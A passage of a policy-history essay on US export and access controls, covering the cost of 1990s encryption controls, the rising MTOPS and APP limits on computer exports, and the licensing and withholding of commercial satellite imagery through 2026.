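In January 1996 a group of thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, forecast that the controls would cost American companies $60 billion in sales in 2000, or 30 per cent of the computer systems they expected to sell that year. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) relayed a newspaper's summary of the forecast to a mailing list of encryption enthusiasts. One member, who wrote as "tallpaul" and opposed the controls, questioned the figure in *A little skepticism over $60 billion* (1996). He agreed that companies would lose some sales, but doubted that buyers would give up IBM mainframes and Windows over encryption, because he thought they could find secure programs to run on them.

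The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, produced another estimate in April 1998. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, reported the lower figure, at least $35 billion over five years, which the lead researcher described as the first systematic calculation from outside the industry. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reported the upper figure, $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also required key escrow. That difference puts the cost of escrow at up to $9 billion a year, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's earlier estimate of $200 million to $2 billion.

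Neither forecast of lost sales was properly tested, because the government dropped most of the controls too soon. It did so in the first month of the year in which companies were predicted to lose $60 billion, and less than two years into the five-year period in the institute's forecast.

The $60 billion figure looks too high, though. *Export Controls* (Elwell 2000), a study for Congress, cites a 1995 estimate that all American export controls together had cost between $10 billion and $40 billion in sales. The industry was predicting a larger loss from encryption controls alone. The rapid growth of online business might explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

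Elwell also argues that lost sales overstate the cost to the country, because the people and money that would have gone into those exports produce something else instead. He thinks the real cost is perhaps 5 to 35 per cent of the lost sales. On that basis, the full $60 billion in lost sales would have cost the American economy between $3 billion and $21 billion. For all export controls together, his best guess was $2 billion to $4 billion, in an economy of $7.3 trillion. He allows that the cost could be much higher if controls slowed innovation at leading technology companies, but considers the evidence for this uncertain.

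A cost that is small for the economy can be large for particular companies, as it was for those that lost business to Brokat in European online banking.

### Police and intelligence after 2000

The NSA approved the relaxations of 2000 knowing that it would be unable to read some of the traffic that followed, according to *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, a 2002 article by Diffie and Landau. They found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Agencies had picked up enough from terrorists' communications that summer to fear an imminent attack.

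Their 2005 history adds that investigators of terrorism seemed to learn more from traffic analysis than from listening to conversations. Traffic analysis is the study of who contacts whom, when and from where, and encrypting a message does not usually hide this information. Osama bin Laden stopped using a mobile phone in late 2001 because American intelligence was tracking it, and al-Qaeda members' use of supposedly anonymous phones led to several arrests.

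Agencies also had other ways to get at content. A 1994 law let the government make telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks, which helped wherever customers did not encrypt for themselves. The NSA may also have kept breaking some strong encryption. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government had the resources to break a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime, twice the length of the export-grade ones. Because many systems share the same few primes, breaking one could open the traffic of about two thirds of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that organisations use to connect their offices. They concluded that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, were consistent with the agency having done this. If these outsiders' inference is right, the agency had a way into much of this traffic that did not depend on the export rules.

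Police had fewer alternatives, since they usually want the contents of a particular suspect's messages or phone. Officials came to call their problem "going dark", meaning they had legal permission to read something but no technical means to do so. In March 2016, the month researchers announced DROWN, President Obama complained that with uncrackable encryption everybody would be "walking around with a Swiss bank account in their pocket". He wanted some concession that would give the government access. Heninger and Halderman compared his remark to a similar one Vice President Gore made in 1997, and presented the three attacks as the result of the earlier compromise.

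Defenders of the controls can still make a good case. Diffie and Landau, who were among the controls' best-known critics, wrote that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The controls probably slowed the use of encryption in ordinary software, at a small cost to the economy as a whole. The NSA had years to prepare before it gave way, and the government did not ask for the controls back even after the September 11 attacks.

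For about thirty of the forty years, the controls had little to hold back because hardly any private customers wanted encryption. What they achieved in the remaining years can't be measured from outside, since the agencies have not published what the controls allowed them to read. Much of the harm fell on people who were never targets, including Americans whose software was less secure than it could have been.

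The compromise over key length did the longest-lasting damage. If officials had refused every licence for encryption that hid messages, browsers sold abroad would have had no export-grade option for an attacker to revive in 2015. But American companies would not have had even a weakly secured browser to sell there, and Brokat would have had still less competition.

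## Why did the speed limits on computer exports keep having to be raised?

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption lasted for years while the computers that could break it got faster. A limit on computer speed goes out of date sooner because it applies to the computers themselves. Between 1994 and 2002, the United States raised its limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia nearly a thousandfold, from 195 to 190,000 units of speed, and in 2006 it stopped using that unit.

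Until the mid-1980s the government controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. This became impractical once companies around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on a first group of them, including IBM's PC-XT. It still controlled the fastest machines, which came mainly from the United States and Japan. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of about ten supercomputers, which they listed by name. The governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think the licensing decisions were arbitrary. In 1991 a published speed limit replaced the list.

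### How MTOPS turned a machine into one number

The limit used a computer's "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A manufacturer calculated how many operations each processor could complete in a second if it never had to wait for data. Operations on longer numbers were weighted more heavily, so a 32-bit operation counted two-thirds as much as a 64-bit one. (Today's limits on AI chips also weight operations by bit length.) The manufacturer then made a smaller adjustment for how quickly data moved inside the machine and combined the results for all the processors into one figure.

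The formula used only facts about the hardware, so an exporter could rate a computer without running a program on it or knowing what the customer's programs did. The same formula covered everything from desktops to supercomputers. The first limit, 195 MTOPS, was a little above the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s.

### The limits and the machines

The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. The Clinton administration had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not go that high. In January 1996 the administration divided the world into four tiers:

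- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2 included South America, South Korea, South Africa and much of Central Europe.
- Tier 3 had about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

The table compares the limits with ordinary hardware of the same years. Most of the limits come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress. Several of the hardware speeds come from *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. From 1999 on, the dates are when changes were announced, and some took effect months later.

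| Date | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 (no tiers yet) | 195 (no tiers yet) | Some workstations passed 195 by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | Multiprocessor workstations reached 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | |
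| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 | Eight-chip computers: about 26,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | One Intel Itanium chip: 6,500 |

By the summer of 2000 a single mass-market chip was more than twice as fast as the 1994 limit for an entire computer. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about as fast as the machines that had needed an export licence for any buyer in China in 1996.

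The limits rose partly because chips got faster and partly because workstation makers started putting several processors in one box. An Itanium chip was about 33 times as fast as the 1991 limit. The 2002 limit was about 29 times the speed of an Itanium chip because it was meant to allow exports of a server with 32 processors.

### Apple's tanks and Sony's console

Apple used the limit to advertise the Power Mac G4. Its 1999 commercial showed tanks surrounding the machine while a narrator announced that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. Lewis's *H200*, an essay critical of export controls on AI chips, still cites the commercial as a symbol of the period.

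The government had not classified the G4 as a weapon, since commercial computers were not on the munitions list. A customer in France could have bought any number of G4s without a licence. A civilian customer in China needed one only for computers above 7,000 MTOPS. Officials were already raising that limit, and a year later the fastest mass-market chip still reached only about half of 7,000 MTOPS. If a G4 bound for China exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, Apple would have had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping it, and a military buyer there would have needed a licence. The commercial misrepresented a notice requirement for some countries as a weapons classification.

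In April 2000 the press reported that Japan's trade ministry had placed export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 because its graphics processing might help guide a missile. The console came under Japanese rather than American law, and Japan's dual-use rules required permission for larger shipments. Sony was selling it in the United States and Europe before the end of the year. The paperwork caused very little delay, but it's hard to imagine any licensing office keeping track of where the consoles went.

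### The controllability test

Goodman and colleagues tried to make the choice of each new limit less arbitrary by starting from three conditions that must all hold for a speed limit to make sense. There must be important military problems that only fast computers can solve. Unfriendly countries must have the skill to work on those problems. And governments must be able to keep track of the computers.

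The last condition led to a test of whether governments and manufacturers could control a given model at a tolerable cost. It looked at six features:

- **Size.** A machine that needs liquid cooling and its own power supply is difficult to move unnoticed.
- **Age.** Owners replace computers after a few years, and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go.
- **Scalability.** If a customer can add processors without the manufacturer's help, a computer that was below the limit when it shipped can be above it a week later.
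- **Installed base.** Companies thought that they would lose track of their machines at some point between about 200 units and several thousand.
- **Sales channel.** A company that sells through dealers and resellers never sees the whole journey from factory to user.
- **Price.** University and corporate departments could often approve a purchase below about half a million dollars, so cheaper machines had a much larger market.

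Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers failed nearly all of these tests in 1995. The company had sold several thousand, many through third parties. A buyer could start with a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then expand it to as many as 36 processors by switching it off and plugging in more boards. Goodman and colleagues concluded that governments could not control machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They assumed that any popular model would become uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, and so forecast that the floor would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

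They then looked for important military uses above the floor, and found one group starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. A limit just below such a group would keep those uses under control without burdening the sale of slower machines. But the limit could not stay there for long, because programmers tend to find ways to do the same task with less computing while uncontrollable machines get faster. Once those machines are fast enough for a task, the limit no longer keeps that use under control.

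The administration set the 1996 civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, in line with the study. It set the military limit at 2,000, well below the study's estimate of what could be controlled, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at that figure.

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) also criticized the study. It found that Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not estimated what tracking them would cost. They had not assessed which countries could put fast computers to military use, although this was part of their assignment. They had about three months, and said that the government did not collect the data they needed. GAO found few foreign suppliers. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries.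 GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

Commerce replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in open markets. GAO had better evidence about foreign manufacturers, but it had answered a narrower question than the study had asked. A Chinese buyer did not need a German supplier if dealers all over Asia were selling American servers. The study's forecast also held up. In August 2000 officials expected a four-chip computer of about 24,000 MTOPS to be on the market that autumn.

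### Which military work needed fast machines?

The traditional reasons for the limit were nuclear weapons, code-breaking and hunting submarines. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce a list, drawn from the Stanford work, of the speeds that supported particular military tasks:

| Task | Speed (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Designing a strike aircraft | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Simulating a nuclear blast | 10,457 to 21,125 |
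| Modelling nuclear weapons in three dimensions | 46,000 to 76,000 |
| Processing signals from several towed sonar arrays | Over 120,000 |

These figures are the speeds of the computers used for the work, and are only a rough guide to the speeds it needed. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules.

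For nuclear weapons, a country's test data mattered more than its computers, because a simulation is only as good as the measurements it uses, and few countries have tested a weapon. In June 1998 the Energy Department reported that faster computers could help China most, especially if a treaty banned all testing. It thought India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had tested weapons that May. Russia had so much test data that it stood to gain less, mainly more confidence in its existing stockpile. A country building its first, simple weapon could manage with personal computers.

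Some kinds of code-breaking were also a poor reason to limit the speed of single machines. Trying every possible key is easy to divide among many computers, since each can test its own share of the keys independently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken DES this way without a supercomputer. Factoring a large public key is harder to divide because its last stage involves solving one enormous system of equations.

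Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in 1998, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They judged the controls still viable but much weaker than before. They found plenty of military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, within the reach of an unfriendly country, and impossible without a computer whose export governments could control.

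### Arzamas-16 and the law of 1997

The 1996 rules left it to exporters to decide whether a buyer in tier 3 was military or civilian. Commerce approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Over the 21 months from January 1996, American companies sent 77 of these machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Some officials and people in the industry told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell military buyers from civilian ones, particularly in China.

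The most embarrassing case was at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, the Russian site where Soviet scientists designed the hydrogen bomb and where nuclear weapons research continues. Its head of computational mathematics, Ivan Sofronov, knew the export question well, having co-written *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper on controllability and cooperation. After the United States refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear-related work, the laboratory obtained IBM machines through evasion of the licence rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 computers and GAO counts 17.

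In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. American officials at first insisted that Russia return the computers. After two years of negotiation, they settled for moving them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in October 1999 in the same town.

In a similar case in 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, China. The machine went back to the United States that November.

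The same month, Congress used the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 1998 to require exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only by sending Congress a written justification and then waiting six months. Commerce also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

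The checks achieved less than Congress hoped. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not what it was doing. Finding out would have taken experts and a detailed look at its records. China allowed no checks until it signed an agreement in 1998. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were backlogged, some for machines no longer fast enough to control. The U.S. House select committee that investigated technology transfers to China concluded in *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of its 1999 report, that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work.

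### Clusters, and the trouble with peak speed

A buyer can get around a limit on single machines by linking several together. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a job over a network, using software to divide the work. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little weight when setting their floor, although they knew of studies in which clusters of about 16 workstations had matched more integrated machines on a considerable number of problems.

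Five years later the gap was much wider. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed in February 2000 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, much of the software was free, and universities around the world taught the methods. In August the President raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's 2000 report pictured a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that the system of controls was ineffective.

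But clusters could not fully replace supercomputers. They do well on jobs with independent parts, such as drawing the frames of an animated film. In a weather forecast, each patch of the atmosphere affects its neighbours, so the processors must constantly exchange results. The networks that linked clusters in the mid-1990s were ten to a hundred times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. Even in 2000, Livermore thought a cluster performed at best about a third as well as the best integrated machines. Clusters also took a lot of labour to run, though Livermore expected this to matter less in India and China, where skilled workers were plentiful and cheap.

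The government never settled how much clustering mattered. The State Department held that it had made fast computers uncontrollable, while an October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match a single fast machine. Both views can be right, depending on the problem the computers are used to solve.

The comparison between 70,000 and 28,000 also depends on MTOPS, a measure that experts had stopped trusting. The rating was based largely on a chip's clock rate and took too little account of how long the processor waited for data from memory and how fast processors could communicate with each other. At a meeting in December 1997, government, industry and academic specialists found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS might do no more useful work than one rated at 3,500, yet only the first would be near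 the licence limit. Adding up the ratings of the computers in a cluster gave an even less reliable measure of performance.

GAO collected twelve other ideas, including counting processors, tying the limit to a published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, and fitting exported machines with remote monitors. Most did not address clusters. Before he left office in January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on fast computers because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required it. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

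### How well did officials justify the increases?

The 1997 law required the President, whenever he raised the notification level, to report whether other countries could supply computers of the new speed, what military uses those computers would have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO reviewed these reports for years and was never satisfied with them.

The August 2000 report discussed 22 military uses of computers with speeds up to the new limit, but a study the Defense Department already had listed 172. The report also omitted that clusters had already passed the new limit, and it did not identify how any particular use would affect national security.

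Officials raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 after accepting the industry's claim that ten companies would soon be selling large numbers of 32-processor Itanium servers. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) found that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to, because they saw no market for such a powerful machine. Commerce said it had reviewed the market thoroughly but did not give GAO the analysis.

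Officials raised the limits in 1994 and 1996 to catch up with computers that were already on sale, but in 2002 they moved ahead of the market because manufacturers asked them to. The commercial stakes in China were small by then. American companies sold China $780 million of computers and components in 2004, while licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled $35 million that fiscal year.

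### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new measure, and the United States adopted it in February 2006. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers in a form like scientific notation) that are at least 64 bits long. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or WT, and a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The formula is:

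APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

Here R is the peak speed of one processor, which is the number of operations it can complete in a clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. W is a weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The formula gives it three times the weight because this specialised hardware was the hardest kind to replace with clusters of ordinary computers.

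Suppose an ordinary processor completes four operations per cycle and runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second. Its peak speed is 6 billion operations per second, or 0.006 teraflops, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.0018 WT. A computer with 400 of these processors scores 0.72 WT. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT, so the manufacturer could sell it to China without a licence. A computer with 420 processors scores 0.756 WT, so the sale would need a licence. With vector processors of the same peak speed, 140 would be enough to reach 0.756 WT.

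The new measure was easier to calculate than MTOPS, and its weights distinguished specialised supercomputers from machines full of ordinary chips. But it still measured theoretical peak performance and rated one computer at a time. In November 2005, 360 of the world's 500 fastest computers were clusters, which are made by linking many computers together.

The change also loosened the controls considerably. Since the 2002 increase, Commerce had approved the export of 29 computers to countries of concern under licences with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would not have needed a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Defense officials admitted that they had not adequately documented how they chose 0.75. The Defense Department told GAO that analysing every military use was impractical, and that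 controls could only keep an adversary from getting the most efficient and reliable machines. Commerce expected licence applications to drop at first, then rise again as chips got faster.

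## How did high-resolution satellite images become something anyone can buy?

Officials lost track of fast computers after they were sold, but an imaging satellite stays with the company that operates it. That company decides what to photograph and who gets the pictures, so a government that licenses it can in principle control every image at the source. Exports of the satellites themselves, like those of communications satellites, came under separate rules. The United States has licensed its commercial operators from the start, yet the public can now buy images sharp enough to show a parked car.

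### From spy satellites to a catalogue

In the first decades of spaceflight only the American and Soviet governments had sharp pictures from orbit, and they kept them secret. Civilian American satellites also photographed the Earth, but even in the mid-1980s their images showed little smaller than 30 metres across. In February 1986 France launched SPOT 1, which took black-and-white pictures at 10-metre resolution, and a French company sold them to anyone who would pay. That spring news organisations published its pictures of the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union began selling 5-metre photographs through a state agency in 1987, and in 1992 Russia offered 2-metre ones.

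American companies that wanted to compete needed permission. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of October 1992 set up the licensing system they still use. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and oceans agency inside the Commerce Department, runs it. No private company had an imaging satellite at the time of the Act, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that rewrote the system.

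Under a directive President Clinton issued in March 1994, officials would look favourably on private satellites whose images were no sharper than those foreign suppliers already sold or planned to sell. In return, companies had to keep a record of what their satellites photographed and let the government interrupt their operations in a crisis. The American company Space Imaging lost its first satellite in a launch failure, then on 24 September 1999 launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of one metre.

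For more than a decade after that, American companies could not sell pictures sharper than 50 centimetres to the general public. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take 41-centimetre pictures, but its owner had to blur them to 50 centimetres for everyone except the US government and a few approved buyers. In June 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 25 centimetres at the request of DigitalGlobe, whose imaging business is now called Vantor. That August the company launched a satellite with a resolution of 31 centimetres.

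### What each resolution shows

An image's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. Halving that width puts four times as many pixels on any object. The table uses a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide as its example. The third column is only a rough guide, because what an analyst can recognise also depends on light and contrast.

| Resolution | Pixels on the car | What an analyst can usually recognise | Who sold it, or where it was the limit |
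|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Less than a tenth of one | Runways, harbours, large buildings | France from 1986; free from Europe today |
| 2 m | 2 | Houses, large aircraft | Russia from 1992; limit for Israel until 2020 |
| 1 m | 8 | A car as distinct from a lorry, a fighter as distinct from an airliner | Ikonos from 1999 |
| 50 cm | 32 | A car as distinct from a van, many types of aircraft | American limit until 2014 |
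| 25 cm | 130 | Many types of vehicle, a hole in a roof | American limit from 2014 |

Coarse images are still useful for spotting large things. In May 2026 Reuters reporters used free images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, to identify a suspected oil slick that covered dozens of square kilometres near Iran's Kharg Island.

Planet Labs, a California company, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. A customer who wants to know when a row of aircraft left an airfield may learn more from daily pictures at three-metre resolution than from a single picture at 30 centimetres.

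### Shutter control, and the purchase of Afghanistan

Under shutter control, the government can order a licensed company to temporarily stop collecting or releasing images. It has never formally done so, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. It came close in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Instead of issuing an order, the Pentagon bought all of its available time over Afghanistan for about $1.9 million a month, so news organisations could not get new pictures from it.

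Buying the images, unlike an order, gave the military pictures it could use and share with allies. It also avoided a dispute with the press, which would probably have challenged an order in court as censorship before publication. CJR suggests that the government would have had a fairly strong legal position, since it would have been instructing a licensed satellite company rather than a newspaper. But nobody has tested that in court, and if the government lost such a case, it would lose the power permanently.

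The purchase worked because there was only one satellite whose time had to be bought. Today, no government could buy all the time on every satellite that can photograph a war.

### The special limit on Israel

In 1996 Congress made a permanent exception for one country, Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment forbids the government to license images of Israel that are more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. NOAA decides what counts as available, and for more than twenty years it limited images of Israel and the Palestinian territories to a resolution of two metres. American customers could buy 50-centimetre images of Syria, while an archaeologist monitoring ancient sites in the West Bank had to use images with a sixteenth as many pixels for the same area.

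The law ties the American limit to the foreign market, so it did not require two metres. Foreign companies were selling much sharper images long before NOAA eased the limit to 40 centimetres in 2020. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking website, lists that change alongside the Afghan purchase in its history of American restrictions. The foreign-availability test depends on officials checking what is sold abroad, and here no one had a strong reason to check.

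### The three tiers of 2020

Under the general licensing rules, NOAA set most conditions in private talks between government departments, and an applicant could wait 120 days or longer and then receive conditions it had never seen. This did little harm while the United States had few rivals. By 2020 NOAA counted 73 American licences held by 51 licensees, but it estimated that more than 250 foreign systems had entered service or reached the planning stage since 2006. The disadvantage was clearest for radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. American companies could not sell radar images finer than 50 centimetres, while foreign competitors sold them at 24. Officials conceded that some operators had arguably set up abroad because American rules were too strict.

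In 2019, NOAA proposed sorting satellites into low and high risk. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high risk. The final rule, which took effect in July 2020, instead sorted satellites by who else could supply comparable "unenhanced data", meaning raw images that have not been improved or interpreted.

| Tier | Who else can supply comparable images | Conditions on the licence |
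|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside the Commerce Department's control, usually a foreign one | Only the minimum, mostly set by law. No shutter control. |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | The same minimum, plus shutter control. To take detailed pictures of another object in orbit, the company needs its owner's consent and must give five days' notice. |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

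An order that stops an American company from selling a picture protects nobody if a French company sells the same one. If only American companies can take the picture, an order to all of them will work, and the government can reasonably ask for time to prepare.

Conditions on a tier 3 satellite last one year, usually counted from the start of operations. The Defense or State Department can get two one-year extensions if it proves its case. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for more, and neither may delegate the request. During those years the armed forces are supposed to learn how to hide from the new sensor, or operate despite it, before a foreign company builds one.

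Commerce can move a tier 2 satellite system to tier 1 and lift its shutter control once comparable images are available from a foreign competitor. Images count as available if someone other than a government can readily and consistently get them, even free of charge from a foreign state. The Defense and State departments can argue for a different tier on security grounds.

Under the old rules, a new company that wanted to sell radar images at 24 centimetres would have received a licence that limited its resolution and restricted where it could send its data. Under the new rules, NOAA has 60 days to decide, and the satellite would probably go into tier 1, with no limits on its radar, because foreign companies already sell such images.

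Foreign availability mattered little in decisions on encryption and computers in the 1990s. In 2020 the Commerce Department made it the first question in a licence application. Applicants do not have to petition for a ruling or wait for the President to decide whether to override one.

The time limits seem to have worked as intended. In the summer of 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 of the temporary conditions, including limits on sharp radar images. That August Umbra, an American radar company, published an image with a resolution of 16 centimetres, compared with the 50-centimetre limit for American radar in 2020.

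### The control on software that reads the pictures

While NOAA was preparing to lift restrictions on the images, another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted software for analysing them. In January 2020 it began to require a licence to export certain programs to any country except Canada. The fear was that the software would help foreign armies. A satellite company can collect far more pictures than people can look at, so a program that finds every missile launcher in a million images is more useful to an army than the images alone.

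The bureau defined the software narrowly. A program needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

- It let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, in satellite images.
- It adjusted the examples to a common size, colour and orientation.
- It used them to train a deep neural network, a kind of AI program that learns from examples.
- It then used the trained network to find more such objects by matching their rotation.

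The control did not cover a program that skipped any one of these steps, and by 2020 programmers around the world were using free tools to train networks to find objects in pictures. The bureau had placed the control in a temporary category of the Commerce list, where controls lapse after a year unless officials renew them, so that the United States could seek agreement from other countries. It renewed the control in 2021 and 2022, extending it to January 2023, when the ordinary renewals ran out.

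The control cannot have kept this kind of analysis limited to friendly countries. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in 2021, uses AI to analyse satellite images, and that on 30 January 2026 a Chinese state newspaper published the company's detailed pictures of American aircraft and ships gathering at bases in the Middle East.

### Withholding without an order

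The US government can also limit access to satellite images without using its licensing power. It buys commercial images and shares them with its partners, and it briefly cut off Ukraine's access to them in March 2025, when President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for the country.

Companies have also held back images themselves. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar (now Vantor) limited or delayed their images of the region. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit distribution of images of its territory.

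Restrictions went much further after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 6 March, Planet began delaying images of the Gulf states and nearby war zones by 96 hours, but at first exempted Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026). Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it indefinitely stopped releasing new images of the region, retroactive to 9 March, except case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet said the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same, Reuters reported (Shakil, 2026).

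Planet said it made its March decision independently, but three people in the industry told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access. Vantor also slowed its releases but denied that the government had asked it to.

The 2020 rule may explain why officials asked Planet to restrict its images instead of ordering it to. They can impose shutter control only on satellites in tiers 2 and 3, and an American satellite is in tier 1 if comparable images are on sale abroad. An order must also cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. A request has no such limits, and Planet's restrictions covered a whole region for almost four months without review by a judge.

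Companies had good commercial reasons to agree. The American government is their biggest customer, as Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who monitors wars from satellite images, points out in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, a *New York Times* opinion video (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025. A company that refused might have lost its best contract even if it kept its licence.

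In early July, Planet lifted the restrictions and released about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that by 30 November Planet was again limiting images of the Middle East at Washington's request, including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon that help measure harm to civilians.

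The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), a Russian-language report from the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. The report also includes an objection from Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, that China can easily supply its own pictures of the same places. NOAA based its 2020 rule on the same argument.

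### What harm and what good have open images done?

Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran's use of commercial satellite photos* (2026) reported that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that Iran had used commercial images to strike American and allied targets. He concluded that American forces must learn to operate in plain view because nearly every country can now get such images, and he did not argue for hiding them.

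It is much less clear that American companies' images helped Iran's attacks. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources. The French research institute Ifri (2026) describes a satellite built by the Chinese company Chang Guang, officially for civilian agriculture and mapping, which Iran used in March to choose targets and check the damage afterwards. The chairman of a House committee alleged that images from Airbus, the European aerospace company, had probably reached MizarVision before an Iranian attack on a Saudi air base on 27 March. Airbus denied it.

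The lack of evidence against Planet and Vantor does less to clear them than it seems, because both began delaying their pictures within two weeks of the first strikes, and a successful delay would also leave no evidence. But this supports only a delay. A base does not move, so an enemy can find it on an old picture. A new one mostly adds the positions of aircraft and vehicles, which are out of date within days. Sam Lair, a researcher at a centre that studies the spread of weapons, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and he suspected that embarrassment explained any restriction beyond that.

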